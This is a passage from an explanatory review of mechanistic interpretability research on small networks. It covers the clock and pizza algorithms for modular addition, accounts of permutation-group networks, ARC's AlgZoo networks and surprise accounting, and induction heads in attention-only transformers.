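2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
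4. The same matrices add up the scores from all the circles.

A small example is 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/7, or 51.4°, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities in step 2 give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78.

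These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, which is where the number 1 sits. Steps 3 and 4 then give the following scores, with a second circle for comparison:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

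Either circle alone would give the right answer, but adding the second widens its lead over the highest-scoring wrong answers from 0.38 to 1.60. The network needs this wider lead much more when it adds modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 on the circle with k = 35, so the two circles together rule it out.

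### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding matrix has appreciable weight at only six, and the later parts of the network use five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that converts the MLP's activations into scores is made almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these five frequencies. These directions leave out less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the predicted cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.

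Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of each ablation on the network's loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and uniform guessing among 113 answers has a loss of 4.73. The trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations halved the loss, and removing only those directions raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. Removing every frequency except the key five from the final scores reduced the loss by 70%. These improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network already gave the right answer a probability of almost 1, but they suggest that the discarded parts are noise and not a second mechanism.

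Four more networks with the same design and different random starting points showed the same pattern. Each used three or four key frequencies, though not the same ones, and removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

This is strong evidence about which quantities the network computes, but weaker evidence about how it computes them. The identities in step 2 require multiplying one input's wave by the other's. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves from each position by that position's share of its attention. In two of the four heads, both the attention shares and the information are waves of the same frequency, so their product contains the terms needed. The other two heads only amplify the embeddings. This accounts for multiplication at two of the five frequencies, and the MLP apparently has to do it for the other three. Nanda and colleagues found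 that a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency describes 433 of the 512 neurons well, but they did not explain how ReLU neurons produce the products.

### What changes during training

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished network's key frequencies, so they could test how much the network relied on them at earlier stages of training. They measured restricted loss, which is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, and excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

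The sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs came near the end of a gradual process. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the key frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed, but excluded loss rose, so the network was relying increasingly on the rotation algorithm, even for pairs it had memorised. The loss on unseen pairs fell sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared.

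Nanda and colleagues attribute the process to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, because the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes later work in which Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data.

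The network may contain much of the algorithm even earlier than these measures suggest. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs trained on modular addition, including some trained on data with so many wrong answers that they never generalised. Idealised networks built from the phases of the waves in their weights were right 95.8% of the time, compared with 0.40% for the real networks. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. However, the idealised networks also contain the researchers' knowledge of what the finished algorithm looks like, which may account for some of their accuracy.

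Researchers can use these measures only after working out the final algorithm. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when a network would grok, and they note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to one task.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation algorithm the clock and showed that a slight change to the network can produce a different algorithm. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, where the head always gave both numbers the same weight. Both kinds reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

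With constant attention, the network can only average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 is at an angle of 205.7°, at a distance of 0.62 from the centre. The midpoint between 0 and 1, which have the same sum modulo 7, is at 25.7°, at a distance of 0.90. These two midpoints lie on one line through the centre, on opposite sides. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on this line, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the circle like a pizza. Doubling the angle of either midpoint gives 51.4°, the position of 1. The network can approximate this doubling using only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

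In the pizza algorithm, the score for answer c on one circle is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The distance is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. For 2 and 6 modulo 7, it is 0.22. A single circle is therefore unreliable for such pairs, so a pizza network has to combine several.

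Zhong and colleagues tested for this difference in three ways. First, they measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses should be the same for an average but not for a product. The similarity was 99% for the constant-attention network and 33% for the ordinary one. They also computed "distance irrelevance", a number between 0 and 1 that is low when the score of the right answer depends heavily on a−b. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Finally, when they kept a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%.

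Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. More ordinary attention made the clock more likely, while wider layers made the pizza more likely, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms these networks used for future study. Perfect accuracy on this task is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the clock. The figures don't show that two thirds of ordinary transformers would use an unknown method, because the threshold for calling an embedding circular was strict and most of the networks had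 partly constant attention.

### Inside the MLP

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP doubles the angle by running it on every input, which shows that it happens but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the mechanism for pizza networks with constant attention. Each neuron mostly uses one frequency and has its own phase φ, which determines the direction it responds to. Its effect on the scores is also a wave, whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Yip and colleagues recognised the sum over neurons as an approximation to the integral

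∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron contributes one rectangle under a curve, as in the schoolbook method for estimating an area. With infinitely many neurons at evenly spread phases, the area would be exact.

In the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the compact-proof method of Gross and colleagues to compute an upper bound on the error from the weights, without running the MLP on all inputs. The resulting bounds were 48% to 70%. Any bound under 100% carries some information, but these were much higher than the measured error, which Yip and colleagues attribute to their incomplete understanding of how the network arranges its rectangles. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron used the same main frequency for its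 input and its output. Within those 100, the integral fitted well (with errors below 10%) for 82% of the frequencies.

The work also corrected the earlier account of pizza networks. Although the network had constant attention, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in its final scores, and the pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker waves at double each main frequency. These waves contribute most to the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed the extra circles, but thought they were left over from early training and had little influence on the predictions.

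A network can therefore have clock-like scores and a pizza-like mechanism. This makes results like those in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) harder to interpret. *Grokking Can Be Steered* used distance irrelevance to check networks trained with several learning rules to add modulo 31. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, so none counts as a pizza by Zhong and colleagues' threshold of 0.6. But a pizza mechanism with enough compensation from doubled frequencies could presumably also score high.

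### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that meets certain conditions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether the clock was a special case of a more general method. Their main example was S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. There are 14,400 possible inputs, one for each ordered pair of rearrangements.

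Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines that Nanda and colleagues found. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks convert both inputs into such matrices, multiply them, and score each possible answer so that the correct one scores highest. In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 85% of the variance in the scores. Removing the more important one from the MLP's activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55.

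Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for S₅ and reached what they call completely different conclusions. They argue that the network relies on cosets, which are blocks of related elements, such as all the rearrangements that put object 1 in fifth place. A typical neuron cancels to zero when the combined rearrangement belongs to its block, so it can fire only for rearrangements outside the block. Twenty-five such blocks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement. Stander and colleagues supported this account with a series of interventions on the network. They found it "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation, even for a task as simple and well understood as this one.

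Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the accounts by trying to turn them into proofs of accuracy. They trained 100 networks on S₅. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on each network's accuracy. The account based on matrix multiplication did not explain the ReLU step, and they could not get a useful guarantee from it either.

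They found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. The most common representation of S₅ has five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and every rearrangement of the five objects permutes these points. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. When all the pairs are present with the right weights, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the "do nothing" rearrangement exactly when z is correct. One run of an idealised network therefore covers all 14,400 inputs, and the rest of the proof bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. The account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn this representation more often than another of the same dimension. The other one needs at least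 100 neurons instead of 25.

The new proof took about a third as long as brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and guaranteed nothing for roughly half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a guarantee departed from their account in specific ways, such as missing pairs of points. They concluded that they understood only about half of the networks, although all 100 had the neuron-level properties that the earlier teams had reported.

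Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results were in the same direction as before. This shows that an intervention can refute an explanation more easily than confirm it. Proofs have the opposite limitation, and Wu and colleagues accept that their proof for the coset account may have guaranteed 0% only because it made wasteful assumptions.

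### Whether different networks learn the same mechanism

If networks trained on similar tasks converge on the same mechanisms, researchers can study a small one and expect the result to carry over. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this hypothesis, in which networks always learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share a general method but differ in the details. Across seven groups and two architectures, they found support only for the weak form. Networks that differed only in their random starting point varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Wu and colleagues later could not confirm their more detailed account in half of the networks trained on a single group, so even the weak form is less secure than it seemed in 2023.

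Some of the structure recurs in very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, trained on pictures of the numbers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains part of the variation mathematically. In a two-layer network, the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), however, researchers still have not fully explained why training produces waves at all, since showing that waves can represent modular addition does not show that training must find them.

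The small input space helps much less with these questions than with measuring accuracy. Anyone can run a network on all 12,769 pairs and count its errors, but clock and pizza networks both make none, so researchers had to decide what else to measure to tell them apart. Even then, the first analysis of pizza networks gave little weight to the doubled frequencies, and the first two accounts of permutation networks missed how the neurons combine. Someone who trains a new network on modular addition, with a different width or form of attention, would have to examine it to learn which known explanation applies, if any.

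## Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple tasks. ARC, which had earlier funded the work on compact proofs, believes it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters. It has not fully understood the next largest network it has studied in depth, which has 432. Both are far smaller than the networks that find the largest of four numbers or add modulo 113. Researchers can explain those larger networks well but not the 432-parameter one, partly because ARC sets a stricter standard for explanations.

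ARC released the collection during a debate about whether interpretability researchers should aim for complete or partial understanding. It argues that those who want complete understanding have put too little effort into slightly complex networks compared with very complex ones. ARC thinks one likely reason is confusion about what "full understanding" means. It proposes that when a network has been trained to optimise some measure of performance, an explanation of the network is an estimate of that measure, deduced from the network's structure.

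### Mechanistic estimates and random sampling

"Mechanistic estimate" is largely ARC's new name for a heuristic explanation, which is derived from the network's structure instead of from running it on random inputs. Such an estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten answers, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output over all 2ⁿ inputs at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Someone relying on sampling would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing yet found in the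 network's structure gives a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs.

ARC compares mechanistic estimates with sampling, using the same amount of computation for each. The expected squared error of sampling with N random inputs is the variance of the output divided by N. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, sampling 10,000 inputs will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

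The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always match or beat sampling for about the same computation. For every architecture, there should be a procedure that takes the weights and an explanation of their structure, runs for about as long as N runs of the network, and has a squared error no larger than that of sampling with N inputs. The same procedure should work for any weights and any N. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, but not much longer.

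This version of the principle has a loophole, since the explanation could just state the network's accuracy. ARC closes the loophole by requiring estimates to be good on average across randomly chosen related questions. Another version also requires a program that builds the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes.

To see why ARC finds the principle plausible, suppose a crude argument gives 50% as the share of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1, while the true figure is 49%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten of the circuit's inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify those ten inputs, because the procedure can check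 the combinations itself. These examples only illustrate the principle, which nobody has proved in general.

ARC is mainly interested in rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

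### Surprise accounting

ARC also has a stricter test, surprise accounting, which it uses to decide whether it has fully understood a network. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one fair coin toss carries one bit. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it had to turn out a particular way for no apparent reason. ARC notes that the two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound but, unlike those quantities, have the same units and can be added.

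ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the same shape, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
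| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, and knowing this reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of connections and takes 15 bits to describe. By itself, it reduces the total surprise of the outputs by barely more than 15 bits. But together with the seven matching pairs of AND and OR gates, it implies that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains in the outputs.

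The person who built the circuit chose one half at random, copied it, negated the copy, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, so there is no further pattern to find. ARC generalises from this example and counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this test, a lookup table fully explains a network that has memorised facts, provided no explanation with less surprise exists. Researchers can therefore meet the test without finding a pattern in real noise.

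The test is hard to apply to trained networks because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation went into training them. The storage size of the weights is an upper limit, but the true number may be much lower.

### Two numbers and 10 parameters

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one number at a time and keep a short list of activations called the hidden state. At each step, the network updates its hidden state h using the new number x:

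h ← ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x).

The hidden state starts at zero, and the network uses the same weights at every step. After the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, converts the hidden state into a score for each position. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd parameters. The inputs are real numbers drawn from a normal distribution, so researchers can't test every possible input, although they could for the networks that add modulo 113 or find the largest of four whole numbers.

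The smallest of the three networks has two hidden neurons, A and B, and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right:

- Each neuron has a weight of −1 on itself and +1 on the other neuron. The new number has a weight of +1 for A and −1 for B.
- After the first number, A − B equals x₀.
- After the second number, A is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B is ReLU(x₀ − x₁).
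- The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A.

For example, if x₀ = 0.5 and x₁ = −0.2, A ends at 0 and B at 0.7. The second position gets the higher score, which is correct because it holds the smaller number.

The trained network follows the same pattern less exactly. One can rescale its neurons, without changing its behaviour, so that the weights on the new number are +1 and −1. Each neuron's weight on itself is then between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron is at least 1. The output weights have the same signs as in the hand-built version.

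The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the same neurons stay on, meaning above zero, so the network is linear. The second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is on at the end, and the signs of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which lie around the line x₀ = x₁, both neurons are on and have opposite effects, so the answer switches where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is the correct place only if a₀ and a₁ are equal.

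In the trained network, they are equal to within about one part in 2^11, or 2,048. The line where the answer switches is therefore off by an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, and the network makes mistakes in the two thin slivers between this line and the correct one. The normal distribution is the same in all directions, so the error rate is the slivers' share of the full circle. This is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

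The surprise is about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of the four weights between the neurons, 4 for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The 4 bits could be saved, because the outer comparisons follow from the sizes of the weights. This account leaves almost nothing unexplained. ARC considers it plausible that training needed about 40 bits of optimisation, mostly to make the coefficients nearly equal, and is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

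### Why checking each region stops working

ARC describes this analysis as "pretty brute force", because it goes through the linear regions almost one by one. Each of the two neurons can be on or off at each of the two steps, which gives 16 possible patterns, and six of these occur. The number of possible patterns grows very quickly as networks get larger.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Possible on/off patterns | Accuracy of hand-built version |
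|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 2^4 = 16 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 2^12 = 4,096 | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 2^160, or about 10^48 | 99% |

Not all these patterns occur, but the number of regions grows exponentially with a network's depth, and a recurrent network becomes one layer deeper with each number it reads. An explanation that goes region by region therefore runs into the same exponential growth as one that goes input by input, and checking every region would soon take far longer than sampling. It would also fail the test of surprise accounting, because if each check adds at least one bit, the total would far exceed the 13,824 bits that 432 weights take up at 32 bits each.

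The 32-parameter network is already too deep for ARC to accept a purely brute-force explanation. ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries, which are changes to the inputs or neurons that leave the network's behaviour almost the same. The hand-built network for two numbers has an exact symmetry: if both inputs change sign, the two neurons swap values and the network's answer flips. Analysing the three wedges where x₀ is positive therefore also explains the other three. In a trained network, such symmetries hold only roughly. Establishing one takes some bits, but it can account for many regions at once.

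ARC derived two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which differ in the symmetries they use and the computation they require. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is about the 10-parameter one.

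### Ten numbers and 432 parameters

With ten numbers and 16 hidden neurons, symmetries were no longer enough, so ARC looked for features in the hidden state. It found that neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate circuit. If s is the sum of their values before a step and x is the next number, neuron 2 becomes s and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − s). Their new sum is the larger of s and x, so it equals the largest number so far, or zero if all of them are negative.

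| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same, except that its maximum leaves out the number before the latest, and neuron 1's maximum leaves out the number before that. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because removing the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while removing any other number leaves it unchanged.

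ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The features are therefore enough to do the task well, but the trained network may not work this way. It has only 16 hidden neurons, compared with 22 in the hand-built network, and ARC could not match most of them to neurons in its own design. Most of the 11 neurons ARC had not explained also have dense connections, so it could not isolate them as it had the first five.

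The descriptions of the first five neurons are also approximate, and the errors are larger for more complex neurons. ARC did not account for these errors, which matters because estimating the network's accuracy requires explaining why it fails on 4.7% of sequences. The hand-built network's 99% accuracy, used as an estimate for the trained network, would be off by 3.7 percentage points. Running the trained network on about 33 random sequences would typically give an equally accurate estimate.

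### Attempts since January 2026

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The method should also work on noisy versions of the network, and ideally on copies trained from other random starting points. ARC would consider success on this network, or on most of the other larger AlgZoo networks, a major research breakthrough.

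Two people described attempts in the comments on the post. One found that simple formulas describe neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 well. The formulas use the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest occurred. The commenter acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy. He also found that the hidden state follows a spiral over time, so its angle records position, and the output weights convert this angle into scores. A shift about a quarter of the size distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from those in which it comes after. Someone replied asking whether he could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

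Keane then worked out which neurons are on at each step for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. With these fixed, every step after both numbers have appeared is linear, so he could combine those steps into a single matrix for each of the 90 ordered pairs. Three directions explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the scores when the largest number came before the second largest, and one direction explained 87% to 93% when it came after.

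Keane's formula is simpler than the region-by-region approach, but it includes only the two largest of the network's ten parameters. When he set the other eight to zero, the network was right every time, so its mistakes must come from those eight. The formula therefore describes how the network reaches correct answers but cannot predict its error rate. Keane was not sure that he had "followed the brief".

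The challenge still appears to be open. None of ARC's later posts announces a solution, and a contest it launched with the platform AIcrowd is about random networks, not AlgZoo. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate.

### Random networks are easier than trained ones

ARC has done much better with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for MLPs with random weights that never runs the network on an input. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates the means and correlations of the activations, one layer at a time. It also tracks some higher-order terms, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

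For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the operations. It also gave useful estimates of probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar computation. It did worse on deeper networks, and in its current form it often takes longer to run than sampling, despite using fewer operations.

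These networks have about 328,000 weights, roughly 760 times as many as the RNN that ARC cannot explain, so parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse. In a wide random network, many unrelated contributions add up to a nearly normal distribution, which a few statistics describe well. Training can make particular higher-order terms important. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) suggests that an estimator for trained networks would need extra information about which of these terms to track, updated at each training step. The 432-parameter RNN is also narrow and uses the same weights at all ten steps. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder to analyse than random MLPs, because the repeated weights make complicated structure more likely.

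### From small networks to language models

ARC argues that fully understanding its AlgZoo networks is "practically a prerequisite" for ambitious interpretability of language models, because large language models can easily do the same tasks. Taken literally, this doesn't follow. A full account of a language model would have to explain how it finds the second-largest of ten numbers, but the model may use a different method from ARC's network, just as different networks learned different ways to add. The language model also has far more neurons. ARC's 16-neuron network has fewer than ARC's own design needs, which may be part of what makes it hard to understand.

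The claim is more convincing if it is about methods. Someone who says a method fully explains a language model should be able to show that it works on a network with 432 parameters, where testing it takes little compute. The success with random networks does not weaken this argument much, since language models are trained, as this network was. However, only ARC and a few volunteers are known to have tried to explain this network, so their failure is limited evidence about how hard the problem is.

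A more practical objection is that few uses of interpretability need an explanation this complete. Neurons 2 and 4 are enough to show whether the network keeps track of the largest number so far, and sampling is enough to estimate its accuracy. Rare failures are the exception, because a small unexplained part of the network could cause them. ARC says it is more interested in such applications than in understanding for its own sake, and that partial success could be useful for them.

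In the forum post *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a reader outside ARC values the comparison with sampling because it gives interpretability a clear goal. Meeting this goal doesn't require human understanding, since ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. A method could therefore meet the 432-parameter challenge without enabling anyone to say what the other 11 neurons do.

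## Induction heads, found in two-layer models and sought in larger ones

Networks trained only to add or sort numbers have no obvious counterpart in a commercial language model. Elhage and colleagues instead trained transformers with at most two layers on ordinary text, so researchers could look for the same parts in larger models trained on similar text. They found induction heads in the two-layer models. These are attention heads that continue a sequence when part of it appears again in the same input. Induction heads are the most often cited evidence that researchers can learn about large models by studying small ones.

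In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) looked for these heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text without changing its parameters. Larger models do contain induction heads, but more recent work suggests that other heads matter more for much of what people mean by in-context learning.

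### What attention-only models can compute

A small example shows why researchers can describe an attention-only model without interpreting its intermediate activations. Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and let H₁ and H₂ stand for what the heads add to the residual stream. For fixed attention shares, the scores for the next token come from

W_U (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + W_U H₂ W_E + W_U H₂H₁ W_E.

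Each term on the right is a path that starts at the input tokens and ends at the scores. A separate formula gives the attention shares, also in terms of tokens. The nonlinear functions in MLPs prevent a split like this. (The equation also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. With 12 heads in each layer, a two-layer model has 13² = 169 paths. A 12-layer model, like the smallest GPT-2, would have 13¹², or about 23 trillion, even without its MLPs.

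A model with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. A one-layer model can also use what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current token together change the score of a possible next token. After "keep … in", for example, a head can attend to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". As in the network that finds the largest of four numbers, one table determines the attention and another determines how an attended token changes the scores. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also mistakenly raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "keep" alone determines which next tokens it raises.

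For a language model, these tables have billions of entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand one-layer models in the way someone might understand a large database. They know what every entry means and how the model uses it, but nobody could keep all the entries in mind.

In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can also change what a second-layer head searches for (the query), what it compares the query with at each position (the key), or the information it moves. Without these interactions, the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, changes to the keys mattered most, and they produced induction heads.

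### How an induction head works

Suppose the model reads "The Dursleys slept. The Durs", with "Dursleys" split into three tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | slept | . | The | D | urs |
| Preceding token, added by the first head | – | The | D | urs | leys | slept | . | The | D |

1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the residual stream. Position 4 now holds both "leys" and the information that "urs" came before it.
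2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 9 uses the current token, "urs", as its query. The keys contain the preceding tokens, so the best match is position 4.
3. The head copies the token at position 4, which raises the score of "leys".

If "leys" comes next, the same steps lead to position 5 and raise the score of "slept". The model can therefore repeat a whole passage one token at a time.

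A one-layer model can't do this because its key at position 4 contains no information about the preceding token. It could learn that "urs" often precedes "leys", but it would need a separate entry for each pair. An induction head applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by giving a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right positions.

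Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights, using the signs of certain matrices' eigenvalues as a rough test of whether those matrices map tokens to themselves. The induction heads scored near the maximum for both matching and copying. The account of the whole model was less certain. A software bug, found later, had hidden some of the connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

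### The search in models with up to 13 billion parameters

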